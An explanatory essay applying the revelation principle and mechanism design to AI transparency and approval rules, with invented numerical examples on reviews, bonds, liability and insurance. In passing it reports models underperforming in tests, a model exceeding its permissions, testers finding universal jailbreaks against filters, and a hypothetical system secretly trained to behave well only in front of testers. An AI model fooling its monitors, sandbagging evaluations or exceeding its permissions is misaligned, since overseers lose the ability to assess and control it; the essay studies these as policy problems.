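# The revelation principle and whether transparency rules can elicit AI developers' private safety information

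## What developers know and regulators do not

The revelation principle is a theorem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who know things the rule-maker doesn't. It shows which decisions can depend on such private information, and under what conditions. Economists have applied it to auctions and to the regulation of firms, and the same problem arises with advanced AI. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them privately and often use them internally before releasing them. A government agency that wants to know whether a system is safe enough to release depends largely on what the company tells it. Lawmakers in several places have responded with transparency rules, which require developers to report or publish safety information. Whether these rules can elicit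 information that a developer would lose money by sharing depends on the incentives they create.

### What private safety information consists of

Developers know what data they trained a system on, what safety problems came up during development and how the system performed on internal evaluations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, cites these as examples of "information asymmetries" between developers and policymakers, and adds that much of the information remains undisclosed. For a decision about deployment, the most useful information is dangerous-capability test results, safeguard failures, incidents, and the system's behavior when the company's own staff use it.

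A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could, for instance, help a novice make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Developers publish many of these results, including some unfavorable ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, cites Anthropic's February 2025 statement that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model might need stricter safeguards, along with comparable warnings from OpenAI and Google. But readers see the results that the company selected, and usually cannot learn which tests it ran and left out.

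Safeguards include filters that block harmful requests and monitors that watch what an AI system does. The developer is normally the first to find out when one does not work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers report whether they have tried to make a model consistently fool its monitors. It also describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their filters. The testers found several ways around them, including "universal jailbreaks", which are inputs that defeat a safeguard across many kinds of request. The developers then used the findings to strengthen the filters.

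Internal use is the hardest of these matters for outsiders to observe. A product on the market generates evidence whether or not its maker cooperates, because users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a system used only inside the company generates no such evidence, so regulators cannot reliably determine on their own which systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. These systems may also be riskier than the public versions. Companies often run "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and may let them write code or launch training runs. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies disclose, for example, how long such a model typically runs without human steering (seconds, hours or days) and what share of the changes to the training pipeline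 a human expert reviews. Outsiders may also not learn of an incident inside the company, such as a model exceeding its permissions, if nobody else suffers a visible loss.

The developer's knowledge is still incomplete. Models sometimes perform worse in tests than in other settings, and no testing before release can reveal every possible failure. The developer therefore has only an informed estimate of the risk, though it is usually better than anyone else's.

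A regulator could use that estimate to decide whether to permit a release, demand further safeguards or prepare for a particular kind of harm. Hospitals, banks and software firms could use it to choose a supplier, which matters because a fault in a widely used model can spread to every application built on it. Rival developers may have the same weakness without having noticed it. Outside auditors need the estimate too, because much of a company's total risk can come from a large internal deployment it never announced.

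### Why a developer might keep it to itself

Developers keep safety problems private mostly for ordinary commercial reasons. Customers may leave, or never sign up, if they learn that a safeguard failed. Regulators or the public may press for a delay, which in a competitive market can shift sales to less cautious rivals. Publishing a failed test may also expose a developer to lawsuits by giving victims evidence they would otherwise lack. Courts have yet to settle how far existing liability law covers AI harms, partly because victims struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice when the developer's risk management is not public.

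Disclosure can help competitors. Charnock and colleagues note that details about computing resources or the relationship between models can reveal a research strategy, or a major training run well before the product appears. They also warn that a precise account of how a safeguard works may help an attacker evade it. Some withholding is therefore legitimate. This makes concealment harder to recognize, because a developer with something to hide can give the same reasons as one protecting real secrets.

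Developers bear these costs, but much of the benefit of disclosure goes to other people. Many potential AI harms fall on third parties who neither built the system nor bought it, and a company that does not expect to pay for a harm gains little from warning about it. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo et al., 2024) that the companies held substantial non-public information about risks and protective measures, had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and had only weak obligations to share some of what they knew with governments. Several jurisdictions have since introduced disclosure duties, so the remark about obligations is dated, but the financial incentives remain.

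Bommasani and colleagues recount how tobacco and oil companies misrepresented critical data while governments were deciding how to regulate them. They add that AI companies may have different motives, and that many have published safety frameworks and spoken in favor of transparency. The comparison is good evidence that firms sometimes hide damaging knowledge when they benefit from doing so, but it doesn't show how often AI developers do.

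Developers also have reasons to disclose what they know. Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosure reassures policymakers, that developers like to be seen as "best in class", and that identifying a worrying practice early is in the developer's own interest. These motives are probably strongest for a company with good news to report. Some practices would damage a developer's reputation if disclosed. Charnock and colleagues concede that publishing only high-level summaries reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a regulator who reads the full account may still find it concerning.

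### Types, mechanisms and equilibria

In mechanism design, a participant's *type* is whatever it privately knows that matters to the decision. An AI developer's type is mainly its own best estimate of how risky its system is. A *mechanism* is a rule that fixes which messages the participants may send and what follows from them. The *outcome* is everything the rule then settles, such as whether the system goes on sale, with what safeguards, and who pays whom. In an *equilibrium*, each participant sends the message that serves it best, given its type and what the others do.

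The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the definition of a mechanism in 1960. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), the Nobel Prize's public summary of the work behind that year's economics prize, illustrates it with the sale of a piano. Erika owns the piano and Peter may want to buy it. Each knows what the piano is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. They name prices at the same time, and if Peter's is higher than Erika's, they trade at the midpoint. The valuations are the types, the prices they name are the messages, and the outcome is who ends up with the piano and for how much.

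If both named their true valuations, the piano would change hands whenever Peter valued it more. But Erika does better by asking for slightly more than her valuation. She loses only those sales on which she would have earned almost nothing, and gets a higher price on the rest. For the same reason, Peter offers less than the piano is worth to him. If each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and both use linear bidding plans, then even in the best equilibrium they trade only when Peter's valuation exceeds Erika's by at least 0.25. That happens about 28% of the time, although a trade would benefit both 50% of the time. Neither needs to be unusually dishonest for this to happen, because both gain by misstating their valuations under that rule. A different rule would change how much they gain.

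Two kinds of equilibrium matter especially for safety reporting. In a *truthful equilibrium*, everyone reports their type honestly, and nobody would gain by misreporting while the others stay honest. In a *pooling equilibrium*, different types send the same message and receive the same treatment, so the regulator learns nothing from the reports.

*Commitment* is the regulator's ability to bind itself in advance to how it will use the reports it receives. The definition of a mechanism assumes this ability, because the rule linking messages to outcomes is fixed before anyone sends a message. Real agencies may find commitment difficult. A regulator might promise leniency to any developer that admits a failed test, then see good reasons to be strict once it has the admission. A developer that expects this will not admit the failure.

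### Transparency rules and approval rules

A *transparency rule* requires developers to report or publish information, whether or not permission to deploy depends on it. For example, California's SB 53 sets disclosure requirements for developers' safety frameworks and for incidents. An *approval rule* requires a regulator's permission before deployment. Medicines, the familiar example, are subject to both kinds of rule. Kwon and Casper observe that drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to the American regulator before and during testing, long before a product reaches the market.

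A duty to report, on its own, governs only what developers disclose. The outcome then depends on how readers respond. Customers may switch suppliers, victims may sue, or an agency may use powers it has under another law. Under an approval rule, the regulator directly controls the most important part of the outcome.

In practice, it can be hard to tell a reporting rule from an approval rule. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a voluntary framework through which developers can give the federal government access to certain models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, so its text creates neither a duty to report nor a need for permission. *The Many Open Questions About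 the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) nevertheless describes the result as licensing in all but name, and notes that the administration has not published the framework. If developers believe that they cannot release a model without going through the process, the framework works as an approval rule even though it is formally voluntary.

### An invented example

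A small example with invented figures can show exactly what private information is worth.

A developer has built a system and knows whether it is low-risk or high-risk. The regulator knows only that 70% of such systems are low-risk and 30% are high-risk. In either case, deployment earns the developer $100m and gives users a further $50m, but it may cause outsiders a $10bn loss. The chance of that loss is 0.1% if the system is low-risk and 3% if it is high-risk. The expected harm is therefore $10m for a low-risk system and $300m for a high-risk one.

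| In $ millions | Low-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's estimate of how likely this type is | 70% | 30% |
| Gain to the developer | 100 | 100 |
| Gain to users | 50 | 50 |
| Expected harm to outsiders | 10 | 300 |
| Net social value of deployment | +140 | −150 |

Society gains if the low-risk system goes out and loses if the high-risk one does. Refusing deployment is worth zero. A regulator who knew the type would allow only low-risk systems, and the average value of that policy is

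0.7 × 140 + 0.3 × 0 = 98.

A regulator who cannot tell the types apart has to treat them alike. Allowing every system is worth

0.7 × 140 + 0.3 × (−150) = 53,

which is still better than refusing every system. Ignorance therefore costs $45m on average in this case, all of it from high-risk systems that a better-informed regulator would have stopped.

The cost changes when high-risk systems are so common that an uninformed regulator should refuse everyone, including developers whose systems are safe enough to allow. If *q* is the probability that a system is high-risk, allowing every system is worth an average of 140(1 − *q*) − 150*q*, or 140 − 290*q*, in millions of dollars. This falls below zero once *q* exceeds 140/290, or about 48%. At *q* = 60%, refusing everyone gives up the $56m that would come on average from allowing only the low-risk systems. Low-risk developers therefore also benefit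 if the regulator can tell them apart from high-risk ones.

The example deliberately makes two harsh assumptions. The developer bears none of the expected harm, and it earns $100m from deployment whichever type it is, so a high-risk developer has as much incentive to deploy as a low-risk one. Suppose the regulator asks developers which type they are and promises to allow only the systems described as low-risk. The low-risk developer tells the truth and earns $100m. The high-risk developer would earn nothing by telling the truth, so it also answers "low-risk" and earns $100m. The regulator therefore still puts the chance of high risk at 30%, and the average value of the policy is 53 instead of 98.

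Dropping the threat of refusal does not solve the problem. If a report had no consequences, the high-risk developer could admit its type at no cost, but it would still deploy and society would bear the expected loss of $150m. The admission is useful only if someone acts on it, and most of the useful actions cost the developer money, so the rules have to give the high-risk developer a reason to admit its type anyway.

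## The revelation principle

A regulator who wants high-risk developers to admit their type could send out a questionnaire, hold interviews, offer several kinds of license or negotiate over many rounds. There are too many possible rules to check one by one, but the revelation principle makes that unnecessary. Whatever any such rule achieves in equilibrium, the regulator can also achieve by asking developers for their types and making sure that none of them gains by lying. So if no rule of this simple kind can achieve a goal, a more elaborate one can't either.

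### The theorem and its proof

A *direct mechanism* asks each participant to report its type and chooses an outcome based on the reports. It is *incentive compatible* if no participant can gain by misreporting its type when the others report truthfully. The theorem is as follows.

For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is an incentive-compatible direct mechanism whose truthful equilibrium produces the same outcome, whatever the participants' types.

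In symbols, let *g* be the rule that turns messages into an outcome, and let *σ*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ) be the message that participant *i* sends in equilibrium when its type is *t*ᵢ. The direct mechanism *h* is then

*h*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ) = *g*(*σ*₁(*t*₁), …, *σ*ₙ(*t*ₙ)).

Roger Myerson, who shared the 2007 prize for this work, explains the construction through a trustworthy mediator in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007). Each person tells the mediator their type in confidence. The mediator works out what each person would have said under the original rule, including any lies, and carries out the result. In the best equilibrium of the piano sale described earlier, Erika asks for 0.45 if she values the piano at 0.3. With a mediator, she reports 0.3 and the mediator asks for 0.45 on her behalf. She gains nothing by exaggerating, because the mediator already exaggerates for her by the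 most profitable amount.

The proof is short. Suppose for simplicity that the only participant is a developer, and let *u*(*x*, *t*) be the value to the developer of outcome *x* when its type is *t*.

1. In the original equilibrium, type *t* sends *σ*(*t*), and no other message *m* would have served it better. So *u*(*g*(*σ*(*t*)), *t*) ≥ *u*(*g*(*m*), *t*) for every *m*.
2. One message it could have sent is *σ*(*t*′), the message of some other type *t*′. So *u*(*g*(*σ*(*t*)), *t*) ≥ *u*(*g*(*σ*(*t*′)), *t*).
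3. By construction, *g*(*σ*(*t*)) is *h*(*t*) and *g*(*σ*(*t*′)) is *h*(*t*′). So *u*(*h*(*t*), *t*) ≥ *u*(*h*(*t*′), *t*), which means that reporting *t* truthfully is at least as good as reporting *t*′.

If a developer could gain by lying to the mediator, it could therefore have gained without the mediator by sending another type's message, and the original behavior would not have been an equilibrium. With several participants, each one compares its options by averaging over the types the others might have. If the others are truthful, the mediator sends the messages they would have sent themselves, so each participant faces the same odds as before and the same argument applies.

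*Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' technical companion to the prize announcement, describes the direct mechanism as a tool for calculation, so nobody needs to run it in practice. A researcher finds the best direct mechanism, which is a well-defined mathematical problem, and then translates it into a more realistic institution. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite did this for sales like Erika's in 1983. They found that, because of the private information, no rule makes the trade happen every time it would benefit both sides if both are free to walk away. They also found that having both sides name prices and splitting the difference, in its best equilibrium, yields average gains as large as any rule can.

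### A review that separates the two types

The developer in the earlier example earns $100m from deployment whichever type it is. The regulator could offer it two routes to market without asking about risk. The first is a staged review, in which outside testers examine the system before each expansion of access. The delay cuts a low-risk developer's earnings from $100m to $85m. A high-risk system fails the review, and its developer earns nothing. The second is an immediate restricted release to a small group of vetted customers, which is worth $40m to either type. Low-risk developers therefore choose the review, and high-risk developers choose the restricted release.

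To convert this into a direct mechanism, the regulator asks each developer for its type and assigns the route that type would have chosen.

| Report | Treatment | Worth to a low-risk developer ($m) | Worth to a high-risk developer ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Low-risk" | Staged review | 85 | 0 |
| "High-risk" | Restricted release | 40 | 40 |

A low-risk developer gets 85 by telling the truth and 40 by lying. A high-risk developer gets 40 by telling the truth and 0 by lying. Both incentive constraints hold, so honesty is an equilibrium.

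If the review never makes a mistake, the reports add little. The regulator could put every system through the review and ask nothing. The reports become more useful when the review sometimes fails to catch a dangerous system. Suppose it passes 40% of high-risk systems. A high-risk developer that lies now expects 0.4 × 85 = 34, which is still less than 40, so it still tells the truth and stays out of the review. Had the regulator reviewed everyone, 40% of the high-risk systems would have reached the public, each with a net social value of −$165m (the earlier −$150m less the $15m lost to delay). Low-risk systems are worth $125m each after the same delay, so the average value of reviewing everyone is

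0.7 × 125 + 0.3 × 0.4 × (−165) = 67.7.

Offering the choice keeps those systems out of general use. If the restricted release of a high-risk system is worth *R* to society, the average value is 87.5 + 0.3*R*, which is higher than 67.7 if *R* is above −$66m.

This depends on the review catching enough high-risk systems. If it passes more than 40/85 of them, or about 47%, the high-risk developer prefers to misreport its risk and hope to pass, so the regulator can no longer learn anything from the reports. The regulator would then have to improve the review or make the restricted release more attractive. At a pass rate of 60%, for instance, the restricted release would have to be worth at least $51m to the developer.

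### From voting rules to hidden actions

The first version of the principle came from work on voting. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved that every significant voting system in which chance plays no role sometimes rewards people for misstating their preferences. His proof used a broader result about *dominant strategies*, which serve a person at least as well as any alternative, whatever others do. If every voter had a dominant strategy under some complicated procedure, an assistant could ask voters for their true preferences and then play those strategies on their behalf. This is the same construction as the mediator's. Vlek, in the lecture slides *Allan Gibbard*, writes it as *v*(*P*) = *g*(*σ*(*P*)), where *P* is the voters' preferences, *σ* gives their dominant strategies, *g* gives the outcome of the original procedure, and *v* is the new procedure that asks for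 preferences directly.

Dominant strategies are a demanding requirement that most mechanisms don't meet. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, proved the principle for dominant strategies and then for *Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each participant only has to do as well as possible on average, given the probabilities it assigns to the others' types. Several economists arrived at this second version independently at about the same time. Myerson (1977) circulated his version in a working paper, *Incentive Compatibility and the Bargaining Problem*, two years before it appeared in a journal.

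More rules work under the weaker standard, but the regulator has to know what participants believe about one another. Dasgupta and his coauthors showed that a decision rule can be truthful under every possible set of beliefs only if it can be truthful in dominant strategies. With a single developer, as in the review example, the two standards are the same because there are no other participants to form beliefs about.

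Myerson's 1982 extension added actions that nobody else can observe. For instance, a regulator may want a developer to keep a monitor running after release but have no way to check. The mediator now also recommends an action to each participant, and the plan is incentive compatible only if all participants do best by reporting their type honestly and following the recommendation. The proof changes little. If participants would have disobeyed under the original rule, the mediator recommends what they would have done anyway.

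A scheme must deter a developer from lying and disobeying at the same time, as well as from doing either alone. Suppose that in the review example, a high-risk developer can spend $20m to secretly train its system to behave well in front of the testers, and that this always works. If it lies about its type without the special training, it fails the review and earns nothing. If it pays for the training but reports honestly, it earns 40 − 20 = $20m. Both are worse than the $40m from honest compliance. But if it lies and also pays for the training, it passes and earns 85 − 20 = $65m. A regulator who checked the incentives to lie and to disobey separately would wrongly conclude that the scheme was safe.

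Regulation was one of the principle's first uses. In 1982 David Baron and Myerson worked out how to regulate a monopolist whose costs the regulator can't see. The Academy credits their work, and parallel work by David Sappington, with replacing the rather arbitrary assumptions of earlier studies.

### When every developer wants to deploy

The same method applies when the regulator has nothing like the review. Suppose the only possible outcomes are "deploy" and "do not deploy", and every developer prefers to deploy. The regulator may choose between them by lottery. Let *p*(L) be the probability that it allows deployment after the report "low-risk", and *p*(H) the probability after "high-risk".

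A high-risk developer tells the truth only if 100 × *p*(H) ≥ 100 × *p*(L), and a low-risk developer only if 100 × *p*(L) ≥ 100 × *p*(H). Both conditions can hold only if *p*(L) = *p*(H), so an incentive-compatible rule must treat the two types alike. The value of deployment cancels from each inequality, so the result would be the same if deployment were worth $500m to one type and $5m to the other. It would also be the same with fifty types instead of two.

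By the revelation principle, this holds for every mechanism with the same two outcomes. The regulator can ask a hundred questions, require a signed statement from the chief executive or interview the staff, but if all answers are free to give and impossible to check, the equilibrium chance of deployment is the same for every type. The regulator's best option is then the better of two blanket policies, allowing everything or refusing everything, which it could have chosen without asking. A bare duty to report, with no check on the answers and no penalty for false ones, therefore does not change which systems reach the public.

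Offering a restricted release instead of refusal does not help either. If the regulator offers full deployment to developers who report low risk and restricted release to those who report high risk, everyone reports low risk, because full deployment is worth $100m to both types and restricted release is worth only $40m. In the review example, the types choose differently because the review is worth $85m to one and nothing to the other. To separate the types, a regulator needs at least one outcome that they value differently enough to make different choices.

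In practice, a company might hold back a system it believed to be dangerous, out of conscience or because an accident would also hurt the company. To that extent it shares the regulator's interests, so the regulator can learn something from the company's claims even without supporting evidence.

### Cheap talk between parties who partly agree

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff and that nobody can check. Crawford and Sobel (1982) give the standard analysis in *Strategic Information Transmission*. They study an informed sender and a receiver who makes no promises in advance and does what seems best after hearing the message. They found that when the sender's and receiver's interests differ somewhat, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth.

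A numerical example shows why. Suppose a system's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the regulator sets the strictness of the system's safeguards on the same scale. The regulator wants strictness to equal risk. The developer would also suffer from an accident, so it too wants stricter safeguards on riskier systems, but its preferred strictness is always 0.1 below the regulator's. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the strictness chosen and the strictness it wants.

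Developers would not truthfully report their exact risk here. If the regulator believed them, a developer with a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5. If the regulator then added 0.1 to every report, the developer would understate by 0.2. But developers would truthfully report whether their risk is below or above 0.7. If they can say only "lower" or "higher", the regulator sets strictness at 0.35 after "lower" and 0.85 after "higher", the average risk in each interval. A developer exactly at 0.7 would like 0.6, which is halfway between these two levels, so it is indifferent. Developers below 0.7 therefore prefer to say "lower", and those above it prefer to say "higher". The regulator's average loss falls from 0.083 with no information to 0.031.

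Reports can be more precise only when the two sides' interests are closer. In this case, a report with three levels is possible only if the disagreement is smaller than 1/12 (about 0.083), and no informative report is possible if it is 0.25 or more. Crawford and Sobel showed more generally that, under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike, provided they coordinate on the most informative equilibrium. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found errors in the original proof that these interval equilibria exist, but they supplied a corrected proof, so the theorem still holds.

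A regulator that can bind itself does much better with the same developer. It could promise to set strictness 0.1 below whatever risk the developer reports, or at zero if that would be negative. Telling the truth then gets the developer as close to what it wants as the scale allows, and the regulator's loss is never more than 0.01. The regulator learns the exact risk but is always slightly too lenient. But the promise is hard to keep, because a regulator that learns the risk is 0.6 would rather set strictness at 0.6 than at 0.5.

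Neither version of this example helps when the choice is between deploying and not deploying. Low-risk and high-risk developers have the same preference in that case, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

### What the theorem does not imply

The revelation principle shows that any equilibrium can be converted into an honest one with the same outcome, which may be a bad one. This is much weaker than what the name suggests, that a clever enough rule can always get people to reveal what they know. In the earlier example, the regulator promised to allow only systems described as low-risk, and every developer answered "low-risk". In the mediator's version of that equilibrium, developers report their types honestly and then all deploy. The reports are now truthful, but the average value is still $53m, and the high-risk developers are honest only because their reports have no effect.

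The theorem also doesn't imply that reports should be public. Myerson's mediator hears each report in confidence, and his trading example shows why this can matter. A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, a buyer values it at either $100 or $20, and each value is equally likely. If the reports are $0 and $100, the mediator has them trade at $50. If the reports are $80 and $100, they trade with probability 5/6 at $80. If the reports are $0 and $20, they trade with the same probability at $20. A seller who values the object at $0 expects $33.33 whether she tells the truth or claims $80, so honesty is an equilibrium, but only barely. If she learns beforehand that the buyer has reported $100, she expects about $66.67 (5/6 × $80) from lying, compared with $50 from telling the truth. Myerson notes that the plan works only because the two report separately.

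Publication can also change the cost of an honest report. In the review example, suppose the regulator publishes every report of high risk but keeps failed reviews confidential. If the publicity costs a high-risk developer more than $40m in lost customers and lawsuits, the developer does better by claiming to be low-risk and failing the review, so the scheme no longer elicits honest reports.

An intermediary who withholds part of what it hears can sometimes get more information to the regulator. In the safeguards example, developers could tell a third party their exact risk if it passed on only whether the figure was above 0.7. If it passed on the exact figure, the regulator would act on it and developers would start distorting their answers again. Mitusch and Strausz (2004) found that when a decision-maker can't commit, a mediator helps if and only if a conflict of interest is possible but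 not too likely. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (2023) gives conditions under which even a mediator with no information of its own makes the sender strictly better off.

A mechanism with a truthful equilibrium may also have untruthful ones. Suppose a regulator asks two developers whether their systems share a flaw, and both know the answer. A developer that reports the flaw must spend $5m on it, and a developer that denies it pays a $20m fine if the other reports it. If the flaw exists and each developer expects the other to report it, both report it, because reporting costs $5m and denying costs $20m. If each expects the other to deny it, both deny it, because denying costs nothing and reporting still costs $5m. Both outcomes are equilibria, and both developers prefer the one in which they deny the flaw.

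Economists noticed this problem early. Dasgupta and colleagues constructed a rule with only good equilibria that acquires a bad one when converted into its direct version. The participants are indifferent between telling the truth and a particular lie, but if they all choose the lie, the outcome is worse for some of them and better for none. Dasgupta and colleagues also proved that under dominant strategies the problem disappears when nobody is ever indifferent between two outcomes. The bad equilibrium did not trouble them much, since people with nothing to gain from lying may well tell the truth. That defense is less convincing for the two developers with the shared flaw, who save $5m each by lying together.

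Even familiar rules can have many equilibria. The Academy reports that the rule Erika and Peter used has infinitely many, some of which realize none of the gains from trade. In 1977, Eric Maskin, who shared the 2007 prize, worked out the conditions under which a designer can make every equilibrium a good one. This is harder than achieving incentive compatibility, and often requires mechanisms that do more than ask people for their types.

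### What the proof takes for granted

The construction works only if the regulator can commit to applying the original rule to each report, even when the report gives it reason to do something else. In the conversion that ends with everyone deploying, some developers report that their systems are dangerous, and the regulator has to let them deploy anyway. If developers doubt that it will, this form of the theorem no longer holds.

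The second step of the proof also assumes that a developer of one type can send any message that another type can. This is reasonable for a form with boxes to tick, but it fails when a low-risk developer can hand over a test log that outsiders can reproduce and a high-risk developer has no such log. The high-risk developer might then tell the truth only because it cannot imitate the low-risk one. A direct mechanism that accepts claims without evidence would make imitation possible and so remove the high-risk developer's reason to be honest.

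The revelation principle also requires reports to be free to send. Suppose that an application for deployment must include a detailed safety case, and that a convincing one costs almost nothing to write for a low-risk system but $120m to fake for a high-risk one. High-risk developers would not apply, because deployment is worth only $100m to them. If the regulator converted the application into a simple question about type, all developers would answer "low-risk", because a false answer would cost nothing. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* points out that most theoretical work on communication has assumed one of two extremes, either that people can withhold information but not lie, or that they can lie freely (cheap talk). Many real safety reports fall in between, because a false one takes effort to write and carries some risk of exposure.

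The standard theorem applies to a single designer, but a large developer may answer to authorities in California, Brussels and London at the same time, each with its own rules. *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) studies several competing designers who can privately tell participants different things about how their mechanisms work. It finds equilibrium outcomes that the standard mechanisms cannot reproduce. A regulator that looked only for its best direct mechanism could therefore overlook outcomes that are possible when several regulators act at once.

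## Payments and liability that depend on the outcome

A payment can lead high-risk and low-risk developers to choose differently if the high-risk developer expects to pay more. The regulator therefore has to tie the payment to an event that happens more often with high-risk systems, such as a failed test or an accident.

### Fees and bonds

Suppose the regulator sells permission to deploy at a fixed price. Deployment is worth $100m to either type, so at $60m both buy and at $120m neither does. They could behave differently only at exactly $100m, where both are indifferent. Charging a different fee for each report doesn't help, because both types compare the same figures and prefer the same report. If developers earned different amounts, a fee would separate them by profit, not by risk. If the riskiest systems were also the most profitable, the fee would drive low-risk developers out first.

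A bond is money that a developer hands over in advance and gets back if nothing goes wrong. Suppose every applicant must post a bond and take a test that high-risk systems fail 80% of the time and low-risk systems 10% of the time. A developer whose system fails loses the bond and may not deploy. If the system passes, the developer gets the bond back and earns its $100m. With a bond of *B* million dollars, applying is worth on average

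- 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × *B* = 90 − 0.1*B* to a low-risk developer, and
- 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × *B* = 20 − 0.8*B* to a high-risk developer.

Any bond between $25m and $900m makes only low-risk developers apply, because applying is worthwhile for them if the bond is below $900m, while high-risk developers expect to lose money by applying if it is above $25m.

Of the low-risk developers, 90% pass, so the average value of the policy is 0.7 × 0.9 × 140 = $88.2m. Allowing every system is worth $53m, and a regulator who knew each developer's type could reach $98m. Without the bond, high-risk developers would also take the test because they would have nothing to lose, and a fifth of them would pass. The value would then be 88.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 × (−150) = $79.2m. The bond therefore adds $9m, even though no high-risk developer pays it.

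A bond can separate high-risk from low-risk systems even if the test is weak. If high-risk systems failed 30% of the time and low-risk systems 25%, any bond between about $233m and $300m would work. But the test would block a quarter of the low-risk systems, and the average value would fall to $73.5m.

These calculations assume that developers care only about their average gain and can raise the money. A small company might refuse a 10% chance of losing $500m even if it would gain on average. The regulator also needs a reasonable estimate of the failure rates, which developers may try to change. If $20m of secret training cut a high-risk system's failure rate to 10%, applying would be worth 70 − 0.1*B* to its developer, and the bond would have to exceed $700m to keep that developer out. If the training cut the failure rate to zero, no bond would be large enough. Fines for false reports work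 like the bond, with an audit in place of the test.

### Liability and limited assets

Under liability, the payment depends on the harm. If developers had to compensate victims in full, a low-risk developer would expect to pay $10m and keep $90m of its gain. A high-risk developer would expect to pay $300m, which is $200m more than it earns, so it would not deploy. Developers would not have to report anything, because each would act on its own estimate of the risk.

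But a developer cannot pay more than it has. If the high-risk developer owns assets worth only *A*, a $10bn accident costs it *A*, and it expects to lose 3% of *A*. If *A* is below about $3.3bn ($100m/0.03), this expected loss is less than the $100m it earns, so it still deploys. Economists call such a company *judgment-proof*. Raising the damages doesn't change its decision, because an accident already takes everything it owns.

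The problem is worse for rarer and larger disasters. A 0.5% chance of a $60bn loss has the same expected harm, $300m, but liability would deter only developers with more than $20bn to lose. Courts also have to connect the harm to the developer. If victims of the $10bn accident won compensation only half the time, the asset threshold would double to about $6.7bn. If they won less than a third of the time, even a developer with unlimited assets would deploy.

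The bond needs far less money than liability because a high-risk system fails the test 80% of the time but causes the accident only 3% of the time. A $25m bond can therefore deter a developer that liability would deter only if the developer had $3.3bn. Liability is still useful where no good test exists, and it also affects whether a developer tests its system.

### Insurance and compulsory cover

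Governments could require developers to insure against the full loss. An insurer would then have to cover the $10bn, and the developer would pay a premium before deploying. If the insurer could tell the types apart, it would charge a low-risk developer about $10m and a high-risk one about $300m. The high-risk developer would then choose not to deploy, no matter how few assets it had.

If the insurer cannot tell them apart, it has to charge both the average expected loss, which is

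0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 300 = 97.

Both types still gain $3m by deploying, so compulsory cover excludes neither. If the share of high-risk systems rose slightly, to above about 31%, the premium would exceed $100m and neither type would deploy. A premium that ignores risk is a flat fee, and it fails for the same reason as other flat fees.

An insurer can improve on this by giving every applicant the test from the bond example for free. About 69% pass, and about 9% of those are high-risk, so the premium after a pass is about $35m. After a failure it is about $235m, and the developer gives up. A fifth of the high-risk systems still pass, and the average value is $79.2m, the same as with a free test and no bond. Insurance solves the problem of limited assets, but the insurer then has the regulator's original problem of finding out who is risky.

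*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI-related losses seen so far. If insurers priced those policies without regard to how risky a developer's systems are, the policies would weaken the deterrence that liability creates. But *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) cites efforts by major insurers to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. Exclusions restore some of the deterrence for developers with enough assets to pay damages, although they also raise doubts about whether anyone would sell the cover that a compulsory scheme requires.

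### Paying for honest answers

A regulator may also have to let developers keep some profit to get honest answers. Economists call this an *information rent*, the profit a developer keeps only because the regulator cannot see its type. In the earlier review example, an honest admission had to be worth at least the $34m that a high-risk developer could expect from lying.

The classic analysis concerns costs. Suppose a regulator is willing to pay developers to run a monitor on their systems. Running it costs half of the developers $20m and the other half $60m, and only the developer knows its own cost. To get every developer to run the full monitor, the regulator has to offer each of them $60m. Each low-cost developer then keeps a rent of $40m.

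The regulator can reduce the rent by offering a second contract for a monitor that covers half as much activity and costs half as much to run.

| Contract | Payment ($m) | Profit of low-cost developer ($m) | Profit of high-cost developer ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| Half monitor | 30 | 20 | 0 |

The low-cost developer does no better by claiming high costs, so it accepts the full monitor, and its rent falls from $40m to $20m. The high-cost developer takes the half monitor. If the full monitor is worth $100m to the public and the half monitor $65m, the public benefit minus the regulator's payment averages 0.5 × (100 − 40) + 0.5 × (65 − 30) = $47.5m. Paying everyone $60m would yield 100 − 60 = $40m.

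To make this saving, the regulator gives up a worthwhile safeguard. The missing half of the high-cost developer's monitor would cost $30m and be worth $35m, but asking high-cost developers for more would make it more profitable for low-cost developers to imitate them.

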